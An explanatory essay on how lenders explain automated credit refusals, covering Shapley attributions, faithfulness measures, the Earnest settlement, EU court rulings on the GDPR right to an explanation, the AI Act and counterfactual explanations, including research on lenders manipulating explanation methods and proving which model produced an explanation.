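Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which Baseline Shapley leaves out the factors that would have made the most difference. A short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

In half of the possible orders, credit history switches before card use, so credit history adds nothing and card use adds the full 4. In the other half, the reverse happens. Each factor therefore adds 2 on average.

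| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A two-reason notice would name late payments and credit inquiries. If the credit bureau had recorded her card use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it. If her log-odds were 3.5 above the cutoff, correcting either omitted factor would have got her the loan, but correcting either named one would not. The lender could also have changed the notice by grouping the factors differently. If it had treated credit history and card use as one factor, that factor would have contributed 4 and come first.

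Ranking the factors by the last column can also fail. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor's value in that column would reflect it. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule.

The two-reason notice is faithful if it means only that late payments and inquiries had the largest shares under this method of division. But an applicant who reads that they were the "principal reasons" will probably conclude, wrongly, that they are what she most needs to fix.

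### Why "faithful" needs a specification

More generally, Shanklin and colleagues argue that a test of faithfulness has no definite meaning until someone specifies three things: which altered inputs to try, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They compare three established measures that make these choices differently:

- Infidelity is the error in the changes that a feature attribution predicts when someone alters the inputs. A low value is better.
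- Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when it receives only the features that the explanation names. A small fall is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when someone removes those features. A large fall is better.

Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes-or-no inputs that gives a score of 20 when all four are present, then compared three explanations of that score.

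| Inputs named | Infidelity | Score with only the named inputs | Score without the named inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The first explanation has the lowest infidelity, the second is the most sufficient and the third is the most comprehensive. Any two of the measures therefore rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding an input never lowers its score.

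One constructed example proves that the measures of faithfulness can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do for real credit models. Still, if a regulator requires "faithful" reasons without specifying which measure applies, a lender could look for one that its explanations pass.

### Explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, everybody wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision has some incentive to give an explanation that she cannot use against it.

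The bank can choose the explanation method, the settings, the comparison data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large weight to the first input, while an attribution based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. In another test, two models gave the same prediction in 94% of cases but had different SHAP explanations for one of those cases. A lender with several equally accurate models could therefore pick the one with the most convenient explanations.

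Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods measure different things and need not agree, but point out that no fact about the model makes any one method's explanation the correct one. They conclude that after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable in adversarial settings, and that a regulator who will not allow companies any discretion has to forbid black-box models.

That seems too strong for credit notices. A lender typically produces its notices with one system, so if it has to fix and record the method in advance, it cannot pick the most convenient explanation for each applicant. It could still choose a system that keeps an embarrassing factor out of every notice. An auditor with access to the model could check for this by comparing how often a factor contributes heavily to denials with how often it appears in the notices.

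### Tests of software for credit notices

Some explanation software works much better than chance. Blattner and colleagues tested commercial and open-source tools in a study for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. They trained several credit models on real credit bureau records and treated anyone with an estimated default probability above 10% as refused. They then used each tool to identify the four main features behind the refusal for each of 3,000 people.

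The researchers didn't know the correct reasons for each refusal, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused one on the four named features. If the model would approve that applicant, some other feature must have mattered. In the second, they improved the refused applicant's values on the four features and checked whether the model would approve the applicant. The table gives the averages for the complex models, some of which used hundreds of features.

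| Source of the four features | Lookalikes approved | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the applicant | 28% | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance on these models. It did better on a simple logistic model, which approved 18% of LIME's lookalikes, compared with 27% for random features. How a vendor used SHAP also mattered. Some tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP value and ignored whether it was positive or negative. Such a ranking can select a feature that helped the applicant, as in the letter that blamed income when income had counted in her favour. The complex models approved up to 24% of these tools' lookalikes.

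The two tests roughly correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and they give different results for the same software. People who share the four features named by the best tools are nearly always refused too, yet improving those features overturned at most 15% of the refusals. Blattner and colleagues explain that four features among hundreds have a limited effect, that many applicants were far above the cutoff, and that people who share those features tend to resemble the refused applicant in other ways too. The low figure does not make the notices false, since the law requires the principal reasons, not changes that would secure approval. But an applicant who improves everything listed in her notice may well be refused again.

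These results also weaken the argument from disagreement between methods. The better tools often named different individual features, but most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped features into families, such as mortgage delinquency. The study is weaker evidence about bad faith, because the vendors were trying to perform well and were not defending a decision against an applicant. It also could not test how well lenders translate a model's features into the reasons an applicant reads in the final letter, because the data provider had hidden some feature descriptions.

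### The Earnest settlement

That last step was one of the issues in a case against the student loan company Earnest Operations. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's July 2025 announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. The company denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

The full agreement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the notices allegedly came to give the wrong reasons. Employees who turned down an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the applicant's type of degree, the school's rank and the school's "cohort default rate" (the average rate at which its former students default on loans). If the real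 reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out the reason for the lending model's refusal "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

The attorney general also alleged discrimination and weak controls. Earnest's use of the cohort default rate allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and until June 2023 the company automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. It allegedly never tested its models for unequal effects. Until 2018, employees could override the models' recommendations, with no written policy on exceptions and no set practice for recording them.

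Most of the failures in the notices look like ordinary record-keeping failures. Adding "school's default rate" to a menu of reasons requires no interpretability research. The refinancing model was originally a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen, so an employee with access to the points could have seen how many the applicant lost because of the school. When an employee overrode the model and wrote nothing down, explanation software could not have recovered the reason, because only the employee knew it.

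Regulation B already addresses menus that omit the actual reason for a denial. Under a passage of the regulation quoted by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks, a lender does not meet the requirement "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The attorney general alleged that Earnest knew or should have known that its practices were unfair or deceptive, but did not allege that anyone had kept the school factors off the menu to hide them, though the omission affected applicants in the same way whether or not it was deliberate.

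The automatic system's failures may have been technical, but the agreement does not give their cause or frequency. Even so, a lender that had kept the application data and the right version of the model could have rerun the case with a method such as Baseline Shapley instead of asking an employee to guess.

The remedies also mostly concern records. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, parameters and dates of use. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction, and it must keep documentation of its decisions for four years. It must also be able to validate every reason on every notice. With these records, an auditor could repeat the calculation behind a notice, but someone would still have to decide which calculation counts as validation.

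Earnest must also have methods "to ensure the use of interpretable models", a term the agreement does not define. The lack of a definition could cause difficulty later, since Bassan and colleagues found that combining just two linear classifiers can make explanations intractable.

### If a language model made the decision

Suppose a lender gives a language model the whole application, including bank statements and a letter from the applicant, and asks it to approve or refuse. The CFPB's commentary distinguishes factors that a system scored from factors that a person reviewed. This case fits neither category well, because there is no list of scored factors and no person made the decision. But the general requirement would still apply, so the notice would have to describe the factors the system "actually considered or scored".

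The lender could prompt the model to explain its output, but the explanation would be more generated text, which might be plausible without being faithful. A lender that copied it into the notice without testing it would be in much the same position as the Earnest employees who had to supply a reason without knowing what the model had done.

Testing is possible, at least in outline. Shanklin and colleagues describe two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, that researchers first developed for text, where one can delete some words or keep only those words. The lender could remove every mention of late payments and see whether the probability of refusal falls. However, the model might treat the gap as a sign of risk, or infer the late payments from the bank statements.

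Replacing sections might work better than deleting them. If the lender divided the application into eight sections and used Baseline Shapley, with an approved applicant's sections as the replacements, it would need 256 versions of the application. If the model's answers varied and the lender ran each version 20 times, explaining one refusal would take 5,120 runs. Some versions would contain contradictions, for example by combining one person's stated salary with another's payslips. Nair and colleagues warn that a model may be unreliable on combinations unlike its training data, and recommend treating closely related inputs as one. The lender would also have to keep the exact model and instructions, which could be difficult if an outside supplier replaces the model every few months.

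If replacing the sections on payment history and existing debts changed the result most in such tests, the lender could truthfully write that these were the main factors. It could not truthfully cite one late payment in March unless it had tested that too. The tests might also reveal an awkward factor, such as spelling mistakes in the applicant's letter, which the lender would have to disclose under the commentary's rule about the age of a car. If no section made much difference, the lender would have no specific reason to give. Telling the applicant that the system rated her too risky would be too vague, so the lender probably could not use the model for refusals and still comply with the Act.

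A safer design is to have the language model fill in a fixed form and use a scorecard to make the decision. The reasons would then come from the scorecard, and if the form contained facts such as income or the number of late payments, the applicant could check them against her own documents. But the lender might instead ask the model to rate her "employment stability" out of ten. If the rating was low, the lender could truthfully list employment stability as a principal reason for the denial, and Regulation B would not require it to explain the rating.

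## The right to an explanation in EU law

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to tell rejected applicants the reasons for the refusal. In the EU, legal scholars argued for years over whether people had a comparable right to an explanation of automated decisions. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of its preamble. Recitals guide how an EU law is interpreted but do not create rights.

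### The dispute over Articles 15 and 22

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do in advance, from explaining why the system reached a particular decision, which is possible only afterwards. Article 22 lets people contest a decision but does not mention an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for notices that companies usually provide before making a decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore read the phrase as covering only how the system works in general.

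Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in a reply later that year that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, so it must at least help them exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that a general account of a system was separate from an explanation of an individual decision, since anyone who knows exactly how the system works and what data went in can work out why it gave a particular result. This is true of a scorecard but helps less with a large neural network, because an account complete enough to reproduce every decision may be too long for anyone to use.

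### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified only as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then called Bisnode, had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from the agency's answers how it had arrived at her score. The agency had told her, for example, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The agency then disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided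 that the agency had already done enough. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

Under Austrian law, an enforcement order has to leave no doubt about what the company must do. The Vienna court also thought it highly probable that the agency's answers were false (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). The agency had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused to trust her to pay €10 a month.

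It appointed a university professor to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data would receive the same value.

The ranges would have shown CK how close she was to a different value on each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency had actually used the formula it disclosed. No other proposal in the European cases comes as close to a test of faithfulness. But the list would have contained other people's data, and the agency regarded its formula as a trade secret, so the Vienna court referred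 the matter to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

### What the Court of Justice decided

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. This reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. The Court also used recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had discounted as non-binding, to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding.

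The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", and neither an algorithm nor a list of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them, but the provisional English text of the judgment does not include this point.

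The Court also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. A company that cannot explain its model would therefore have to change the model or stop using it for such decisions. But the Court asked only for a short account of one result, and the hardness proofs do not show that such an account is always infeasible to compute. The Court suggested that a national court might be satisfied if the company told the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

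The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to establish that it was true. The Court of Justice answered this question together with two others, and its answer includes no such requirement. It did hold that if the agency had sent the operator a different assessment from the one it showed CK, the agency must give her the one it actually sent and explain how it reached that result. An unfaithful explanation therefore breaks the law, but the person who receives it has no clear right to the material she would need to show that it is unfaithful.

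A regulator might get more information than the person affected. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk is incompatible with this rule. The data protection site datenschutz-notizen notes that the provision has not been repealed, but authorities may no longer apply it. A commentary on the ruling, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), notes that consumers still cannot demand the weights directly. But an authority that has the formula can at least run it and compare the result with what the company told the customer.

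### When a score is itself a decision

The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) depends on there being an automated decision covered by Article 22. Credit agencies used to argue that they made no decisions and only supplied scores to companies that did. The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 in the case of the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden had asked whether Article 22 applies when an agency passes a score to a third party. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party relies heavily on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

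Without this rule, a refused applicant could be left without an explanation. The lender would have to give her one but might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would have no duty to tell her.

It is still difficult to prove that somebody relied on the score. LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless someone shows otherwise. Two months later, OLG Nürnberg, a higher regional court, held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility of influence is not enough.

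Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a similarly strict view on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's score in 2019. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain the score, because such scores generally determine whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone based a particular decision about this customer on the score.

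This means that someone who suspects a bad score is hurting her has to identify a refusal that it caused, even though the evidence is usually in the files of the company that refused her. The Bayreuth presumption seems fairer, since that company or the agency can easily show what role the score played. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports another reference to the Court of Justice on automated credit scoring, so the Court may have to return to the subject.

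### Austria after the judgment

The Austrian Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a separate 2018 complaint on 28 May 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* does not name the credit agency, but gives a merger date that matches that of Dun & Bradstreet's predecessor, so the agency is probably the same firm. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018, both meaning "very good creditworthiness". The agency pleaded trade secrets but never specified them or submitted them to the court. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

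A decision of 25 September 2025 by the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), gives more detail on what an explanation must contain. A man had hired a firm to arrange his energy contracts, and in October 2023 the firm applied on his behalf to the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier's software had fetched a score from the credit agency KSV1870 and rejected him automatically.

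The authority considered the supplier's automated refusal lawful because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking them by hand at half an hour each would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 could not use this exception because it had no contract with the man and was not negotiating one. The authority banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consents.

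Both companies had also failed to explain themselves. The supplier denied having taken an automated decision in the sense of Article 22 and referred the man to KSV1870's information. KSV1870 had sent him a list of variables, with the remark that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. It was equally unimpressed to learn that missed payments lower a person's creditworthiness. It ordered both companies to tell him, in terms an average person can understand:

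- which of his data went into the score, and by what mathematical and statistical principles
- how much each input mattered and how it affected the result
- what the score could mean for his contracts.

The man said his score was 403, and the authority inferred from a letter from the supplier that it refused anyone with a score of 400 or above. A short, useful explanation would have told him what could have lowered his score by four points. KSV1870 lowered it after he threatened to sue over incorrect data and its staff reviewed his score by hand. By then he had signed a more expensive contract with another supplier.

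The authority imposed no fine, and the published decision does not mention any test of the explanation against the scoring model. No test was needed, because the explanation was plainly empty. If KSV1870 had given a specific but false reason, such as the man's address when the real reason was an old debt, the authority could not have detected this from the letter alone.

The legal basis for such cases may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. Its draft would allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them, so a supplier would no longer need the argument about 18 employees. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years.

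### Fines and orders elsewhere

Before these cases, the best-known rulings concerned drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favour of drivers who wanted to know how the companies used automated systems to manage them. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found that this review was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. It also ordered Ola to explain automated decisions about its drivers, including those based on fraud scores.

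On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority imposed the only sizeable fine in this group of cases, €492,000, on a financial company over credit card applications that the company's software had rejected without human involvement. Some of the rejected applicants had good credit scores, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* (2025). When customers asked for the reasons, the company sent them boilerplate, as datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports.

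| Company | Date | Outcome | Problem with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Ola | 4 April 2023 | Orders to explain | Mostly silence about the decisions in dispute |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CK's case) | 27 February 2025 | Right to an explanation confirmed | Vague, and probably untrue |
| Unnamed Austrian credit agency | 28 May 2025 | Order to explain | Vague, after a denial that it held any scores |
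| KSV1870 | 25 September 2025 | Partial ban and order to explain | Vague |
| Unsere Wasserkraft | 25 September 2025 | Order to explain | Silence |
| Financial company in Hamburg | 30 September 2025 | €492,000 fine | Vague |

In most of these cases, the company had given no explanation or only a vague one, which an authority can establish from the correspondence alone. There is no sign that any authority or court ran a company's model to check an explanation. Even in CK's case, the suspicion of falsehood arose because CK was refused despite a very good rating. A company that sent its customers specific, plausible but wrong explanations would probably have avoided most of this enforcement.

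### The AI Act's additional right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills one of the gaps in the GDPR. A bank can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee properly consider each case, but Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee makes based on the output of a listed high-risk system.

To explain such a decision, the organisation using the system (the deployer) will often need the instructions that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. But the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Article 13 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and left Article 86 at August 2026. Deployers may therefore have to explain decisions before providers are required to give them instructions, unless the postponement of the classification rules means that Article 86 has no effect for those sixteen months.

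The gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed under the GDPR could also reopen under the AI Act. An energy supplier that receives only a number from a credit agency may not count as "using" the agency's AI system. If only the agency counts as the deployer, the agency could again say that the supplier took the decision. A court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning, but the AI Act defines its terms differently from the GDPR.

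Article 86 of the AI Act may matter less for consumer loans, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets a consumer ask the lender for a clear explanation whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* connects this article with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. A refused borrower would probably rely on the directive instead of Article 86.

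### Rating explanation methods against the Act

None of these provisions specifies a method for producing explanations. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues published a way to rank such methods. They started with 30 survey papers covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. They scored each method from one to five on several properties, divided the scores by five, and weighted them by how strongly they thought each provision required the property: 1 for mandatory, 0.75 for preferable and 0.5 for partly required.

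For Article 86, they average faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Faithfulness here does not include covering the model's full rationale. Robustness combines stability, at full weight, with resistance to manipulation, at half weight. DiCE, a counterfactual tool, has marks of one for stability and four for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness is

(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4

The table applies the same calculation to four of the methods.

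| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, which finds counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME, which fits a simple local model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for Article 13 and for the technical documentation providers must prepare. LIME's low ranking fits its poor results in the FinRegLab tests. The middle rankings are less convincing. Anchors ranks second despite the lowest possible mark for stability, because brevity counts for a third of the total. DiCE loses points for instability, although the Court of Justice has accepted its type of explanation in principle.

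Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings stayed the same. They did not vary the marks, which are probably the weaker part. ChatGPT proposed the initial marks, and the researchers then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They present the results as a guide to choosing a method, not as proof of compliance, and have not yet tried the scores on systems in real use. Companies also have to pass on the results a method produces, and KSV1870 could have calculated perfect SHAP values and still sent its customer the same list of variables.

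## Counterfactual explanations and how to verify them

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations more than seven years before the Court of Justice suggested that they might satisfy the GDPR. In the paper's example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns how the decision depended on his income, but nothing about the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the law required it.

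### Searching for the nearest approval

The software looks for an invented applicant x′ who minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's output for the invented one, and y′ is the output that would secure the loan, such as a 20% risk of default. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the two applicants differ. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to y′. The search resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the invented applicant's data instead of the model's weights.

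For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is how far a typical applicant's value lies from the median. A given change therefore counts for less if applicants vary widely on that input.

For the woman whose estimated risk was 31%, suppose each $1,000 reduction in card debt lowers the estimate by 3 percentage points and each extra year at her address lowers it by 6. Suppose also that the lender considers only whole thousands of dollars and whole years. The median absolute deviation is $5,000 for card debt and 1.5 years for time at an address. Any one of three changes would bring her estimated risk just below the 20% cutoff.

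| Change | New risk | Thousands of dollars plus years | Changes divided by MAD | Same, but squared before adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 less debt | 19% | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Two more years at her address | 19% | 2 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| $2,000 less debt and one more year | 19% | 3 | 1.07 | 0.60 |

If the raw numbers are added up, the smallest change is two more years at her address. With the recommended measure, it is paying off $4,000. Squaring favours several small changes over one large one, so with the third measure the smallest change is to do some of each. All three counterfactuals are true, and nothing about the model determines which measure is right.

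The same thing happened with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For one strong student, a plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with an impossible grade average of −1.6 and a slightly lower entrance exam score. The recommended measure changed only the exam score, lowering it from 48 to 32.4.

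For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule out that race influenced the decision, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

### What the lender is promising

An applicant who reads "you would have got the loan with $4,000 less card debt" may reasonably conclude that this change would have reversed the decision, that no smaller change would have, and that she will get the loan if she pays off the $4,000. A regulator has to decide which of these claims the lender must be accountable for.

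One run of the model is enough to check that a proposed change reverses the decision, but Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest such change is NP-complete for neural networks. A regulator could ask for a more limited guarantee by fixing a list of steps for each input, such as $500 of debt or six months at an address. With forty inputs and ten steps for each, there are 400 ways to change one input and 78,000 ways to change two. A credit model can run through all of these quickly, so the lender could certify that no smaller change on the list would have worked.

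Whether an applicant can act on a counterfactual explanation depends on more than the model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that one action can change several inputs. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If he finds a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, he may qualify with a raise of less than $5,000 because his length of employment has also grown.

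An applicant who follows the advice may also overshoot. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without telling her how to get a cheaper one.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignored links between inputs. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and that a counterfactual can help people find errors in their data without one. This is a good defence when the data is wrong, because correcting a debt that the credit bureau overstated by $4,000 changes only that entry. It's a weaker defence when the lender is advising someone on what to do over the next year, because changing one input may then change others.

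### Choosing and manipulating the answer

Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so the lender has some control over what the applicant learns. Barocas and colleagues warn that searching for the easiest change could hide that a decision rested largely on something the applicant cannot change. She would then believe that the outcome had been within her control. This is one reason to keep the US requirement that lenders state their principal reasons, which can include facts the applicant cannot change.

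The lender could offer several counterfactuals or let applicants try changes on a website. But each answer reveals a little about the model. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) cites research on using counterfactuals to reconstruct a company's model, and on privacy risks to the people in its training data. A lender will probably resist unlimited queries from the public, though it has less reason to refuse an auditor bound by confidentiality.

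A dishonest lender could also train its model to mislead the search software. Common search software starts from a person's own data and improves the result step by step, so it may settle on a distant solution when a nearer one exists. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks to deceive an auditor who compares how far two groups would have to change to get a better result. The software found similarly distant solutions for both groups. After a small secret change to the favoured group's data, such as altering a man's age by half a year, the same software found much nearer solutions for that group.

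On data about crime in American communities, an auditor would have seen average distances of 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. With the secret change, the average for the others fell to 1.8. On German credit data, the change roughly halved the distance for men. The manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as an unmanipulated one.

An auditor who only checked that each counterfactual reversed the decision could miss this, because the distant counterfactuals also reverse it. They give the false impression that no smaller change would. Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise to the starting point cut the favoured group's advantage from about twenty-fold to 1.2-fold. Using fewer inputs or a smaller network also helped. Their attack assumes that the lender knows which software the auditor will use, and they did not test whether it works otherwise. Trying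 every change on a fixed list would avoid the problem for those changes, because the result doesn't depend on where a search starts.

### Advice that outlasts the model

Paying off debt takes time, and the lender may retrain its model before the applicant returns. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often advice still works after the model changes. They trained 20 small networks on four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each, for example by slightly changing the weights, changing the network's size or retraining it on resampled data. They tested the advice from eight methods on these versions.

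On a breast cancer dataset, advice from Wachter and colleagues' original method still worked for 96% of the model versions with slightly changed weights, but for only 50% of those retrained on the same data from a different random starting point. A lender could therefore invalidate half of its advice just by retraining its model on the same customer data.

Methods designed to give robust advice did better. One of them, RobX, tries small random variations of its advice on the current model. If the results are unstable, it moves the advice towards a training example that the model securely places in the favourable class. RobX's advice remained valid at least 99.4% of the time for every dataset and type of model change. But the stricter of its two settings required people to make larger changes than any other method did. In the loan example, the lender might tell the woman to pay off $6,000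 when $4,000 would be enough today.

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, and a regulator should check which changes to the model it covers. APΔS certifies, with a stated confidence, that its advice will remain valid after small random changes to the model's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its advice remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start. The certificate was correct, but it covered the kind of change that altered the fewest predictions.

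Barocas and colleagues describe another solution, which they credit to Wachter and colleagues, in which the law could treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended change, the lender must approve her, even if the model has since changed. This shifts the burden of future model changes from applicants, who bear it under robust advice, to the lender, which at least knows when it plans to retrain. For ordinary credit, a promise valid for, say, six months seems the better rule, with an exception if the applicant misses a payment in the meantime. An auditor could use the lender's records to check whether applicants who followed the advice got their loans.

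### Proving which model gave the explanation

A lender might also decide with one model and explain with another. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system to rule this out without making the lender reveal its weights:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the weights but does not disclose them.
2. The applicant submits her data along with a random number.
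3. The lender returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model and the agreed method produced them but reveals nothing more about the weights.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The explanation method needs random samples. The system generates them from the applicant's number and a secret number that the lender has already committed to, so neither side can pick convenient samples. In tests on small neural networks with a standard version of LIME, producing a proof took at most 90 seconds and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

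This partly answers Bordt and colleagues' objection that a bank can adjust its explanations to suit itself, because the bank can no longer swap models or settings between applicants. But it could still commit to a manipulated model at the start. The proof also cannot improve the explanation method, which matters here because LIME did poorly in the FinRegLab tests.

A counterfactual should be easier to prove than a LIME explanation. The proof would have to cover only two runs of the model, one on the real application and one on the changed version. It would confirm that the change reverses the decision, but not that it is the smallest change that does so.

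### When the input is a document

If a language model reads the application as text, every word is part of the input, including the lender's instructions to the model. The applicant cannot see those instructions, but rewording them might affect the decision more than anything she could do.

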